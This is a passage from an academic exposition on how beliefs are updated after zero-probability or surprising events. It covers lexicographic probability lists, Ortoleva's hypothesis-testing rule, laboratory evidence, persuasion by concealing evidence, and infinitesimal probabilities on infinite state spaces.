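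Van Camp and colleagues show that the most cautious convex choice rule that agrees with a coherent set of pairwise preferences always comes from the set of all lists that respect those preferences. Some convex choice rules do not come from any set of lists. They report that a convex rule must also satisfy a weak Archimedean axiom to come from one, and they have found that this axiom is sufficient when there are two states.

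### Side bets on moves that nobody expects

Experimental economists often want to know what players believe about moves that never happen. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) considers a game in which Ann can stay out, which gives each player 2. If she comes in, she and Bob each choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, Ann stays out because both players would choose S if she came in.

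An experimenter who wants to test this explanation faces two problems. If Ann bets on what Bob would do and then stays out, no one can settle the bet. If Bob bets on what Ann would do after coming in, he expects the experimenter to call off the bet, so he doesn't care how he bets.

Forcing Ann to come in could change the beliefs that the experimenter wants to measure. When Ann gives up a safe 2, Bob may infer that she hopes for 3 and will choose B. If she could not stay out, he would have no reason to infer this.

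Siniscalchi's solution is to pay the bets according to strategies that the players report in advance:

1. Each player privately reports a complete strategy, and chooses between two bets on the other's report. Bob, for example, can take a prize of 1 if Ann reports "come in, then S", or a prize of 1/2 if she reports any strategy that starts with coming in.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player then plays the game, and the experimenter carries out the other player's reported strategy.
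3. The selected player has an equal chance of receiving the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having played as reported. The other player gets a fixed payment.

Ann's bet now has consequences even if she stays out, because Bob has reported what he would do. Bob's bet still pays nothing if Ann reports that she will stay out. He has a reason to bet carefully only because we assume he is structurally rational, meaning that his strategy is a best reply to every distribution in some perturbation of his beliefs. Every perturbation assigns a positive probability to Ann coming in. If Bob is certain that she would then choose S, he strictly prefers the bet on S.

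Siniscalchi proves that this design does not change which strategies are structurally rational in the game, that reported strategies match actual play, and that each bet correctly bounds the player's conditional belief. The proof depends on the assumption that players are structurally rational. Sequential rationality, the usual standard for such games, requires each choice to be optimal given the player's belief at that point. It allows Bob to take the prize of 1/2 even though he is certain that Ann would choose S after coming in, because he expects both bets to pay nothing.

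A tie-breaker whose list covers all of Ann's strategies would also bet according to his conditional belief. But if Bob takes the prize of 1/2, the experimenter can't tell whether he doubts that Ann would choose S or doesn't care about an event he gives probability zero.

Unranked options create a similar difficulty. A car manufacturer that must choose between battery and fuel-cell research will pick one even if it hasn't ranked them, and an observer may mistake the choice for a preference. Siniscalchi suggests adapting recent experimental designs that let people decline to choose, and using the continuity axiom to check whether an apparent preference could be genuine.

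### Zero probabilities in the laboratory

Some experiments have asked people directly about possibilities they had ruled out. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, gave students a story about stolen jewellery and asked how likely each character was to be the thief. In the first experiment, with 57 students, 76% gave the owner's son, Chad, a probability of exactly zero, and the average was 1.5%. Some of the students then learned that Chad had wrecked a friend's car and needed money for the repair, and their average rose to 34%. In the second, 58 students read the same story, and the new information was that the owner's husband had secret gambling debts. His average probability rose from 1.6% to 39%.

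Bayes' rule allows a much smaller increase. Other students in the first experiment estimated the probability that Chad had wrecked the car, first without knowing who the thief was and then after being told it was Chad. Their average estimate rose from 40% to 79%. By Bayes' rule, learning that he had wrecked the car should therefore roughly double the probability of Chad's guilt, to about 3%.

These results count against Bayes' rule as a description of how the students revised their beliefs, but they don't test what people do after a probability-zero event. The students thought it quite likely that Chad had wrecked the car. Under both the ordered-surprises rule and Bayes' rule, someone who gave Chad's guilt probability zero should have kept it there. Basieva and colleagues also accept that an experiment can't distinguish a probability of exactly zero from an extremely low one. The students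 may also have taken the news about Chad as a hint, since the experimenters had chosen to mention it.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) paid 344 participants according to how accurately they judged the contents of an urn. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. After watching 20 draws, participants estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and poured its contents into the first.

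Before this happened, 327 participants had given the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100%. Some had good reason, because the experimenters had told them the urn contained only two prizes. But 182 of the 193 participants who had heard that new prizes might be added also left no probability for one.

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the ratio between their old probabilities when a new possibility appears, a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. About a fifth of participants kept the ratio exactly, and most of the others changed it only slightly. The ratio shifted systematically in just one of the four versions of the experiment, in which participants had received the warning and the new prize was high. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, reports that people eventually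 abandon their old model if the whole situation may have changed.

The ordered-surprises rule doesn't require people to keep these ratios, because μ1 can assign any probabilities once an event has contradicted μ0. But the experiment suggests that people carry over much of their old belief when the old possibilities remain.

Neither study offered participants the bets that distinguish an updater from a tie-breaker. An experimenter could offer a choice between a bet that pays $1.01 if a coin lands on a face and one that pays $1 if it lands on a face and $1,000 if it lands on its edge. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and chooses the first bet must give the edge a probability of at most 1 in 100,001. If she switches to the second bet when the first pays only $1, she may be a tie-breaker, but she may also be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who gives the edge a very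 small positive probability. The experimenter could lower that bound by raising the prize on the edge, but not to zero.

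## Evidence that is improbable but not impossible

An observer watches someone toss a coin. Her first level μ0 describes a fair coin, and her second level μ1 describes a coin with two heads. The first 1,000 tosses all come up heads. Under μ0 this has probability 2^-1000, or about one in 10^301, which is tiny but not zero, so by the ordered-surprises rule she stays with μ0 and still gives the next toss an even chance of tails.

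No run of heads will move her to μ1, because a fair coin can produce any finite sequence. She would have to learn something that μ0 excludes, for example by turning the coin over and finding a second head. Using μ1 to break ties hardly helps. After the 1,000 heads, she would prefer a bet that pays $1 on heads to one that pays $1 on tails, but she would still prefer one that pays $1.01 on tails to either.

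An ordinary Bayesian who initially gives the two-headed coin a probability of one in a million does much better. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so after n heads they are about 2^n to a million. The odds are slightly better than even after 20 heads, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and more than a thousand to one after 30.

A defender of ordered lists can reply that the two-headed coin belongs in μ0. If the observer gives it a weight of one in a million there, she learns from the tosses just as the Bayesian does, and keeps the lower levels for what she thinks impossible. But then she must think in advance of the two-headed coin and every other pattern that might change her mind. Lindley's scientist had the same problem. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, compares this to requiring a chess player to choose a complete strategy before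 the first move.

### Testing the first hypothesis

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, lets a person give up her first belief when the evidence was too improbable under it. She has a finite set of hypotheses, each of them a probability distribution over the states. She also has a weight ρ for each hypothesis, and a threshold ε that is at least 0 and below 1. The hypothesis-testing rule has three steps:

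1. Before any evidence, she adopts the hypothesis with the highest weight, which we can call μ0.
2. When she learns E, she keeps μ0 if μ0(E) is above ε, and applies Bayes' rule to it.
3. If μ0(E) is ε or less, she works out ρ(μ) · μ(E) for every hypothesis μ, including μ0. She adopts the one with the highest product and applies Bayes' rule to that.

A Bayesian would compare the hypotheses by the same products but then average over all of them, whereas Ortoleva's decision maker acts on one hypothesis at a time. The working-paper version, *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010), gives the example of an investor whose economic model assigned a very low probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, she may doubt the model. Ortoleva finds it realistic that she relied on one model until then, since estimating every conceivable model takes a lot of effort.

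Suppose the observer gives the two-headed coin a weight of one in a million and the fair coin the rest, and sets ε at 0.001. The last two columns compare her with the Bayesian:

| Heads in a row | Probability under the fair coin | What she does | Her probability of heads next | The Bayesian's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/512 | no test | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | tests, keeps the fair coin | 0.5 | 0.501 |
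| 19 | 1/524,288 | tests, keeps the fair coin | 0.5 | 0.672 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | tests, adopts two heads | 1 | 0.756 |

She believes the coin is fair through the first 19 heads, then becomes certain at the twentieth that it is two-headed. If the next toss is tails, she goes back to believing the coin is fair, because she reapplies the rule to all the tosses and the two-headed coin's product is now zero. Luo and Qian (2022), in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*, prove that the order in which she receives pieces of information never affects her final belief, as long as the pieces don't contradict each other.

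### Every exact sequence is improbable

Ten heads lead to a test because their probability, 1/1,024, is just below the threshold of 0.001. But a fair coin gives every sequence of ten tosses this probability, so HTTHTHHTHT leads to a test as well. This false alarm does no harm under Ortoleva's rule. She adopts the fair coin again because a two-headed coin can't produce this sequence.

Dominiak and colleagues add a threshold to the ordered list instead. In their version, she uses the first level that gives the evidence a probability above ε:

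P(A | E) = μk(A and E) / μk(E), where k is the lowest number with μk(E) > ε

This version has no weights, so after ten heads she moves straight to the two-headed coin, however implausible she finds it. After HTTHTHHTHT she is stuck, because the sequence has probability 1/1,024 under μ0 and zero under μ1.

She needs enough further levels to give each of the other 1,023 sequences a probability above 1/1,000 at some level. Two more levels are enough, but one is not, because a single distribution can give at most 999 sequences a probability that high. For example, μ2 could spread its probability evenly over the 512 sequences that start with tails, and μ3 over the 512 that start with heads. After HTTHTHHTHT, she would then absurdly conclude that the first toss had been bound to come up heads. An eleventh toss would halve these probabilities, so the new levels would fail too.

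Ortoleva's rule avoids this because it compares the hypotheses with one another instead of comparing each one with a fixed number. However, Dominiak and colleagues prove that any threshold list that gives a belief after every event fits Ortoleva's rule, though perhaps with different hypotheses and a different threshold.

### Ordered lists as a special case

If ε is zero, she tests μ0 only after an event to which it gave probability zero. Ortoleva's rule then reproduces any ordered list, provided that the weights fall steeply enough from one level to the next. Dominiak and colleagues show how to choose them. Start with a disjoint list, and let δk be the smallest positive probability that μk gives to any state. Set v0 = 1 and

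v(k+1) = vk · δk / 2

and then divide each of these numbers by their total. For the six-state coin, δ0 is 1/2 and δ1 is 1/8. The numbers are 1, 1/4 and 1/64, and the weights are 64/81, 16/81 and 1/81.

To see why this works, suppose μk is the first level that allows E. It gives E a probability of at least δk, so its product (before the division) is at least vk · δk, which is twice v(k+1). No later level can have a product above v(k+1), so she adopts μk. For instance, after "the worn edge or a marked spot", the product is 1/8 × 16/81 = 2/81 for μ1 and 1/81 for μ2.

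With flatter weights, her beliefs may fit no ordered list at all. Dominiak and colleagues give the three levels the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

| She learns that the coin is on | Product for μ1 | Product for μ2 | Adopts | Probability of the worn edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything but a face | 1/3 | 1/6 | μ1 | 1/8 |
| the worn edge or a marked spot | 1/24 | 1/6 | μ2 | 0 |

These beliefs break the chain rule. Given "not on a face", she gives "the worn edge or a marked spot" probability 1/8. Given "the worn edge or a marked spot", she gives the worn edge probability 0. By the chain rule, the probability of the worn edge given "not on a face" should be 1/8 × 0 = 0, but she gives it 1/8.

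Her reasoning still seems sensible. The evidence had only a 1/8 chance under μ1 but was certain under μ2, and she finds μ1 only twice as plausible as μ2. The Bayesian who switches to the two-headed coin hypothesis reasons in the same way. An ordered list rules this out, because evidence that is merely improbable under a higher-ranked hypothesis never moves a lower-ranked one above it.

Luo and Qian describe such a person by a separate threshold for each thing she might already have learned. Her threshold is zero before the toss. Once she knows that the coin is not on a face, it is at least 1/8, because she then abandons μ1 on news to which μ1 assigned probability 1/8. Luo and Qian prove that her beliefs form a conditional probability system exactly when all of these thresholds can be zero.

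### How little the axioms exclude

Ortoleva starts from a separate ranking of acts for every event and shares most axioms with Dominiak and colleagues: expected utility after every event, Consequentialism and Risk Independence. The new axiom, Dynamic Coherence, applies to a cycle of events A1, A2, ..., An in which learning each event would make the decision maker certain of the next, and learning An would make her certain of A1. It requires her to have the same preferences after A1 as after An.

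For the coin, let A1 be "not on a face" and A2 be "on the edge". If she learns either one, she is certain of the other, so she must bet the same way whichever she learns.

Ortoleva proves that a person satisfies these axioms if and only if her beliefs come from the hypothesis-testing rule with some weights and some threshold. The threshold can be zero if and only if she also satisfies dynamic consistency. The theorem requires that hypotheses never tie for the highest product. If ties were allowed, we could give equal weight to every belief she ever holds and fit any behaviour.

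Weinstein objects that the axioms still permit almost any behaviour. Suppose an agent never rules out a state the evidence allows. She can then be certain of A2 after learning A1 only if A2 contains A1. Each event in a cycle must therefore contain the one before it, so the events are all the same and Dynamic Coherence does not restrict her beliefs.

An election with three candidates illustrates the objection. Suppose an agent initially gives each candidate a 1/3 chance of winning. If she learns that C has lost, she gives A a 90% chance against B. If A has lost, she gives B 90% against C, and if B has lost, she gives C 90% against A. These beliefs make little sense together, yet they follow Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of 2/3, a weight of 0.28 on her initial belief and 0.24 on each of the three later ones. She initially gives a probability of exactly 2/3 to the news that a particular candidate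 has lost, so she tests her initial belief whichever candidate it is. After the news about C, she multiplies the weight on each belief by the probability of the news under that belief. The product is 0.24 for the belief that favours A, 0.216 for the one that favours B, and less for the other two, so she adopts the belief that favours A.

An event with probability 2/3 is not a surprise in the ordinary sense. But the axioms do not limit the threshold to small numbers, and without such a limit the rule makes no definite predictions about ordinary news.

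Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, arrive at the same behaviour without any weights or thresholds. On learning E, a person moves to the belief closest to her prior among those that give E probability 1, and she may measure closeness in her own way. They prove that this minimum-distance updating satisfies the same axioms, and that anyone who satisfies them updates as if by some distance. One distance from the prior μ to a new belief π that leads to Bayes' rule is

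−[√(μ(s₁)·π(s₁)) + √(μ(s₂)·π(s₂)) + ...]

Among the beliefs confined to E, this distance is smallest when π is proportional to μ on E. The formula does not determine a belief if μ(E) is zero, because every term is then zero. In that case, Dominiak and colleagues measure the distance from a second distribution, which gives an ordered list with two levels.

An observer who uses the ordinary straight-line distance shares out the lost probability equally among the remaining states. If she was sure that the six-state coin would land on heads or tails, and then learns only that it didn't land on tails, she gives heads a probability of 0.6 and each of the four "impossible" states 0.1. This update also satisfies the axioms, though she has learned nothing that should make her doubt her first belief.

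### How people react to unexpected news

Ortoleva wanted a rule that covers probability-zero events and also fits how people behave. The working paper quotes the economists Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler, who wrote in 1985 that most people "tend to overreact to unexpected and dramatic news events". According to Ortoleva, the tendency persists among experts and when people have a financial incentive to be right.

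Overreaction alone is weak evidence for a threshold, because people also overreact to news that should not have surprised them much. In the jewellery-theft experiment by Basieva and colleagues, students learned that Chad had wrecked a car, and their suspicion of him rose far more than Bayes' rule allowed, as if they had dropped one hypothesis for another. But other students had given this news a probability of 40%, so Ortoleva's rule could explain the jump only with a threshold of at least 0.4.

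Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, extend minimum-distance updating to evidence such as "80% of similar patients improved", which restricts a person's probabilities without excluding any state. They report an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in which participants received qualitative recommendations from an AI. Participants did not change their beliefs when a recommendation agreed with them, but shifted them a good deal towards a recommendation that contradicted them. Those who knew how the AI produced its recommendations behaved almost exactly like those who did not.

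This is a kind of threshold, but it depends on whether the advice conflicts with a person's belief, not on how improbable she thought the advice was. It therefore supports minimum-distance updating more directly than it supports a cut-off at ε. Dominiak and colleagues also cite evidence that people change their beliefs too little. For example, professional radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

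Rutgers University (2013) announced a talk about an experiment in which people estimated the share of green balls in an urn. The urn sometimes changed without warning. Participants did not revise their estimates after each ball, although existing theories predicted they would. They may have kept a hypothesis until the draws cast doubt on it, or they may not have bothered with small corrections. For a more direct test, an experimenter could show people longer and longer runs of heads and look for a jump like the one between 19 and 20 in the table.

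### Hiding evidence from a judge

A persuader can exploit someone who keeps her first belief for as long as the evidence allows it. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, shows when a persuader benefits from overturning a listener's worldview and when he benefits from concealing evidence against it. In an example from an early version, *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015), a lawyer's client has suffered damage of $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. The lawyer correctly gives these amounts probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge is sure that the damage is either $0 (probability 0.7) or $2,000 (probability 0.3), and adopts the lawyer's probabilities if the evidence rules out both.

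The judge orders whichever refund is most likely to match the damage, and the lawyer wants the refund to be as large as possible. She designs an investigation and must disclose what it finds. The investigation that Galperti works out for her has four possible findings (we assume that the judge settles ties in her favour):

| Finding | When it comes up | The judge concludes | Refund | Adds to the average |
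|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the other cases without damage | no damage | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | nearly all $2,000 cases, and as many without damage | $0 or $2,000, equally likely | $2,000 | $600 |
| 3 | three-quarters of $1,000 cases, and very rarely a $2,000 case | certainly $2,000 | $2,000 | $600 |
| 4 | all $3,000 cases, and the other $1,000 cases | $1,000 or $3,000, equally likely | $3,000 | $600 |

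Without any evidence the judge would order no refund, but with this investigation the average refund is almost $1,800. The third finding persuades the judge for the same reason that 1,000 heads don't change the observer's mind. The damage is almost certainly $1,000, but the judge's first belief gives the finding a tiny positive probability, so the judge keeps that belief and infers $2,000. The average refund would be $1,600 if the lawyer always concealed the $1,000 and $3,000 cases in this way, and $1,500 if she never did.

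A small threshold would not protect the judge. Suppose the judge drops the first belief after any finding that it gave a probability of 0.03 or less. The lawyer can then merge the second and third findings into one that has a probability of 0.6 under the judge's first belief. That belief leaves out the $1,000 cases, so no damage and $2,000 still look equally likely. The judge orders $2,000, and the lawyer averages $1,800.

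A listener who gives something probability zero can behave very differently from one who gives it a very small probability, as Galperti's online appendix to *Persuasion* shows. The example has two states, which the persuader thinks are equally likely. The listener gives the second state a probability of only 0.001, and will take the action the persuader wants if that probability rises to between 1/3 and 2/3. A signal that always comes up in the second state, and 0.2% of the time in the first, raises it to 1/3. The persuader expects this signal to come up about half the time, and the result is nearly the same for smaller positive starting probabilities. But if the listener starts at exactly zero, a signal that can come up in the first state leaves the probability at zero, and a signal that can come up only in the second raises it to one. Neither is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the persuader can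 never succeed.

In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message and another player responds to it. The second player may have to respond to a message that nobody was expected to send. Ortoleva's 2012 article uses the hypothesis-testing rule to choose between equilibria, and Dominiak and Lee (2022) base a solution concept for signalling games on the version of this rule with ε = 0.

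Suppose that half of all workers are able, and that an employer sees a worker take a course. Beforehand, the employer gave weight 0.5 to the hypothesis that nobody takes the course, 0.3 to the hypothesis that one worker in ten takes it regardless of ability, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that all able workers take it and no others do. The observation rules out the first hypothesis. Under Ortoleva's rule, the employer multiplies each remaining hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, which yields 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the second and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the third. The employer therefore adopts the third and concludes that the worker is able. An employer who instead went down the list in order of weight would stop at the second and learn nothing about the worker's ability.

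### What a threshold costs

A person who drops a hypothesis after improbable evidence no longer wants to carry out the plans she made under it, and others can exploit this. For example, suppose the observer with the threshold list, who switches to the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed after ten heads, values money in proportion to its amount.

1. Before the first toss, she accepts a bet on the eleventh that counts only if the first ten are heads. She wins $100 on tails and loses $100 on heads.
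2. If ten heads come up, she is now certain of an eleventh. She accepts a second bet that costs her $200 on tails and nothing on heads. With both bets, she loses $100 either way.
3. Before the first toss, she also accepts a side bet at fair odds that pays her about $99.90 if the first ten tosses are heads and costs her about ten cents otherwise.

Whatever happens, she ends up about ten cents poorer. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss is at most α times the most she can lose on bets she makes after a switch, where α is the probability she initially gives to ever making a non-Bayesian switch. If α is 5% and she can lose at most $100 on bets she makes after a switch, her guaranteed loss is at most $5.

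That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to reject a bad model, but α can be much larger than the threshold. If she switched to a new hypothesis after every possible sequence of tosses, α would be 1, even though each sequence had a probability below 0.001. With Ortoleva's rule and the weights in the table of heads, she switches only after 20 heads, so α is about one in a million.

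Weinstein suggests a way to keep α small without foreseeing every pattern. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, she decides at once which later tosses would confirm it. After HTHTHT, for example, she might resolve to switch if the next ten tosses keep alternating, which has probability 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. Each time she makes such a resolution, she calculates the probability that the fair coin will produce the confirming tosses. If these probabilities never add up to more than α along any sequence, her overall chance of switching is at most α.

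She must also decide how to describe the evidence. HTHTHTHTHT has a probability of 1/1,024 as an exact sequence, but "five heads in ten tosses" has a probability of 252/1,024, well above the threshold. If she records only the number of heads, she tests the fair-coin hypothesis only after ten heads or ten tails, and she never notices that the tosses alternate.

Even an irrelevant detail can make her change hypotheses. Suppose that she gives the fair coin a weight of 0.6 and the two-headed coin 0.4, with ε at 0.1, and a single toss comes up heads. The fair coin gave this a probability of 1/2, well above ε, so she keeps the fair-coin hypothesis. If she also hears that someone next door has rolled a seven on a ten-sided die, the probability of the two results together under that hypothesis is only 1/20, which is below ε, so she runs the test. The fair coin scores 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.03 and the two-headed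 coin 0.4 × 1/10 = 0.04, so she now believes that the coin has two heads. A Bayesian would ignore the die, because it divides both products by ten.

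## Infinitesimal probabilities and infinite state spaces

An ordered list of distributions separates the improbable from the "impossible" by putting them on different levels. A single distribution can do the same if it can use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. According to *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2018), the idea of infinitesimals goes back at least to Leibniz and Newton, and Abraham Robinson showed in the mid-twentieth century that it is mathematically coherent.

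Suppose we add one infinitesimal, ε, to the real numbers, along with everything we can get from it by ordinary arithmetic. A million times ε is smaller than any positive real number, and ε² is infinitesimal even compared with ε. These numbers are again in dictionary order. We compare two of them by their coefficients on the lowest power of ε at which they differ, so 2 is larger than 1 + 1,000ε, and 1 + 2ε is larger than 1 + ε. Every number that isn't infinitely large has a closest real number, called its standard part.

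Halpern turns the list (μ0, μ1, μ2) into the single distribution

(1 − ε − ε²)μ0 + εμ1 + ε²μ2

For the six-state coin, heads and tails each get (1 − ε − ε²)/2, the sound edge gets 7ε/8, the worn edge ε/8, and each marked spot ε²/2. No state has probability zero, so Bayes' rule always gives an answer. If the observer learns that the coin is on the worn edge or a marked spot, her new probability for the worn edge is

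(ε/8) / (ε/8 + ε²) = 1 / (1 + 8ε)

The standard part of this is 1, the same answer as she got from the list.

The two answers differ by an infinitesimal. Each marked spot now has probability 4ε/(1 + 8ε), so the observer is almost certain of the worn edge and divides the infinitesimal remainder equally between the spots. The near-certainty corresponds to the first level of the conditional LPS, and the equal division to the second. Blume and colleagues point out that, with infinitesimals, their rule for conditioning a list is equivalent to the usual definition of conditional probability.

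### One distribution for every utility function

With infinitesimals, the gambler with the die also has a fair price. No single distribution with real-valued probabilities could match her choices for every v above $1, but one that gives the edges an infinitesimal total probability ε can. The two bets tie at v = 1 + 6ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds $1 by less than any positive real amount.

Halpern calls two representations equivalent if they rank all real-valued payoffs the same way by expected value. He proves that, with finitely many states, every list is equivalent to some infinitesimal probability and every infinitesimal probability is equivalent to some list. Any infinitesimal works for ε.

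A coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and tails with probability 1/2 − ε illustrates how to convert infinitesimal probabilities back into a list.

1. Round both numbers to their standard parts. This gives μ0, with 1/2 each.
2. Subtract μ0, which leaves ε for heads and −ε for tails, and divide by ε to get 1 and −1.
3. Remove the negative number by adding twice μ0, which gives 2 and 0, and rescale the result to add up to 1. This gives μ1, with all its probability on heads.

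This is the list for someone who favours heads by less than any positive real amount. With more states, some infinitesimals may remain after the second step, and we repeat the procedure on them. Each round deals with at least one more state, so the procedure ends.

Blume and colleagues had already proved that preferences satisfying their axioms can be represented with infinitesimal probabilities. Halpern explains that their result leaves open whether the infinitesimal probability that matches a given list depends on the utility function. He proves that a single one works for every utility function, so we can treat it as describing a person's beliefs without knowing her tastes.

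### What rounding loses

Philosophers who take conditional probability as basic often use Popper functions, named after Karl Popper. As Halpern defines them, they are conditional probability systems with two rules about which events can serve as evidence:

- If E can be evidence, so can any event that contains E.
- If E can be evidence and P(A | E) is positive, then "A and E" can be evidence too.

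An event that can't be evidence therefore has probability zero whatever she learns. Brickhill and Horsten state the theory for sentences instead of events and add the convention that everything has probability 1 given a contradiction.

Any probability function that can take infinitesimal values yields a Popper function if we calculate the conditional probabilities in the ordinary way and round them to their standard parts. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that we can get every Popper function this way, and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing".

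Halpern disagrees with McGee because rounding infinitesimal probabilities to real numbers loses information that can affect choices. A coin with probabilities 1/2 + ε for heads and 1/2 − ε for tails has the same Popper function as an exactly fair coin, but only someone who holds the first belief would rather win a dollar on heads than on tails. McGee's conclusion is therefore right for someone who only needs her new real-valued beliefs after updating, but not for someone who uses infinitesimal differences to break ties.

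### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

So far the set of states has been finite. Infinite sets of states matter even for finite games, because players can have infinitely many beliefs about each other. With infinitely many states, some Popper functions no longer come from any list.

Halpern's first example, which he credits to Robert Stalnaker, is a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The events are the finite sets of tickets and the sets that leave out only finitely many. If a person learns that the winning ticket is in a finite set, she considers all the tickets in that set equally likely. If she learns only that the winning ticket is in a set that leaves out finitely many, she gives every finite set probability zero.

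Suppose these beliefs came from a list, and take the first level that gives any ticket a positive probability. She considers any two tickets equally likely given that one of them has won, so this level must give every ticket the same positive probability p. But then any group of more than 1/p tickets has a total probability above 1.

In a lottery with infinitely many tickets, we can give each ticket an infinitesimal probability ε. Any k tickets then have probability kε, and all the tickets except k have probability 1 − kε. Someone with these probabilities prefers a bet on five tickets to a bet on four, and a bet on all but four tickets to a bet on all but five. Halpern shows that no lexicographic probability system produces these preferences.

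In the second example, each ticket is infinitely more probable than the one before. If she learns that the winning ticket is in some finite set, she is certain that it is the highest-numbered ticket in that set. In a list, the level for ticket 2 would have to come before the level for ticket 1, the level for ticket 3 before that, and so on, with no first level. Halpern allows infinitely long lists but requires every group of levels to include a first one. The ordered-surprises rule needs this condition because it uses the first level that allows the evidence. Infinitesimals work here too, if we allow infinite exponents. We can give ticket n the probability ε^(N − n), where N is an infinitely large whole number, which makes each ticket 1/ε times as probable as the one before.

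Halpern's example with four states, where only pairs of states can be evidence, fails for a different reason. The odds between its states are inconsistent around a cycle, so no distribution can produce them, even with infinitesimals. The beliefs don't form a Popper function, because the larger events that contain the pairs can't be evidence.

Such cycles can't arise in a game whose players never forget what they have learned, because any two pieces of evidence a player might receive are then either nested or mutually exclusive. Halpern proves that a list always exists in this case if the beliefs are countably additive, though more than one list may fit. For example, if the only possible evidence is "heads" or "tails", every list that covers both leads to the same updates.

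### Rényi, van Fraassen and Spohn

The three classic theorems about ordered families of probabilities deal with the infinite lottery in different ways. Rényi allowed measures with an infinite total, and orderings without a first element. For the fair lottery, he needs only two measures. The first gives 1 to any set that leaves out finitely many tickets and 0 to any finite set. The second counts the tickets in a set, and we can't rescale it into a probability distribution because its total is infinite.

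Van Fraassen used only probability distributions, but let each have its own range of events. For a lottery with infinitely many numbered tickets, the nth distribution covers only the first n tickets and makes them equally likely. For a finite set of tickets, the distribution to use is the one whose range ends at the highest number in the set.

Spohn required every level to cover the same events, so his families are lists in the sense used here. He could do this because he considered only countably additive probabilities, for which the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Both lotteries violate this condition because, before she learns anything, every ticket has probability zero, yet some ticket is certain to win.

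Countable additivity also rules out any other ordering without a first level. Suppose there were an endless sequence of mutually exclusive events, each infinitely less probable than the next. Given that one of them has happened, each would have probability zero, so their probabilities would add up to zero instead of the 1 that countable additivity requires.

Spohn proved that every countably additive Popper function comes from exactly one countably additive list of a certain kind. The levels of this list must not overlap too much. On infinite sets, this requirement can mean several things, and Halpern distinguishes three conditions. To state them, we choose for each level an event to which it gives probability 1.

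| Kind of list | Condition on the chosen events |
|---|---|
| Disjoint | No two of them overlap |
| Mutually singular | Each level gives probability zero to the events chosen for all other levels |
| Structured | Each level gives probability zero to the events chosen for later levels |

If the levels are countably additive and form a finite or countable list, the three conditions are equivalent, because we can remove the later events from each earlier one without changing its probability. Spohn's theorem also covers longer lists, but only structured ones.

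Halpern's example amounts to a dart that lands on a line from 0 to 1. The first level spreads probability evenly along the line. Each point then gets its own level, in an order where every group of points has a first member. The axiom of choice guarantees that such an order exists. This list is structured, since the first level gives each point probability zero. It isn't mutually singular, because the event chosen for the first level would have to leave out every one of those points, which would give it probability zero.

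Halpern uses the vertical and horizontal lines across a square to show that the other two conditions differ. He spreads one level evenly along each line. Two lines meet in at most one point, so the levels are mutually singular, but he says that they are not disjoint. Whether they can be made disjoint depends on set theory. If the continuum hypothesis is true, a construction by Wacław Sierpiński lets us remove countably many points from each line so that no two lines meet, which makes the levels disjoint.

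If she learns that the dart hit one of two particular points, this list makes her certain that it hit whichever comes first in the order, which seems arbitrary. But a Popper function that treats all points alike can't be countably additive, so Spohn's theorem doesn't cover it. Given that the dart hit one of an infinite sequence of points, such a function would have to make them all equally likely, which countable additivity rules out, as in the fair lottery.

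*Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability, and regularity* (2022) shows that the standard argument against a fair lottery on the whole numbers extends to every fair lottery with infinitely many outcomes. Someone who uses that argument to defend the theorem, on the grounds that the fair infinite lottery it excludes makes no sense, would also have to give up the dart that is equally likely to land anywhere, an ordinary example in probability textbooks.

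### Why infinitesimals are more general

Halpern proves that every list has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, even if both the list and the set of states are infinite. The fair lottery shows that the converse fails. One might hope that countable additivity would restore the match, as it does for Popper functions, but Halpern has a counterexample. States 1, 2, 3 and so on have the probabilities

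1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, ...

Rounding gives μ0, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The remainders, divided by ε, are 1, −1, 1/2, −1/2, 1/4 and so on. To turn them into a second level, we would have to remove the negative numbers by adding a multiple of μ0. The multiple must be at least 4 for state 2, 8 for state 4 and 16 for state 6, and it keeps doubling. No multiple is therefore large enough for every state, although one always would be if there were finitely many states.

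The meaning of countable additivity is less clear with infinitesimals. The sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on should approach 1, but 1 − ε is larger than all of them. Halpern therefore adds the coefficients of each power of ε separately.

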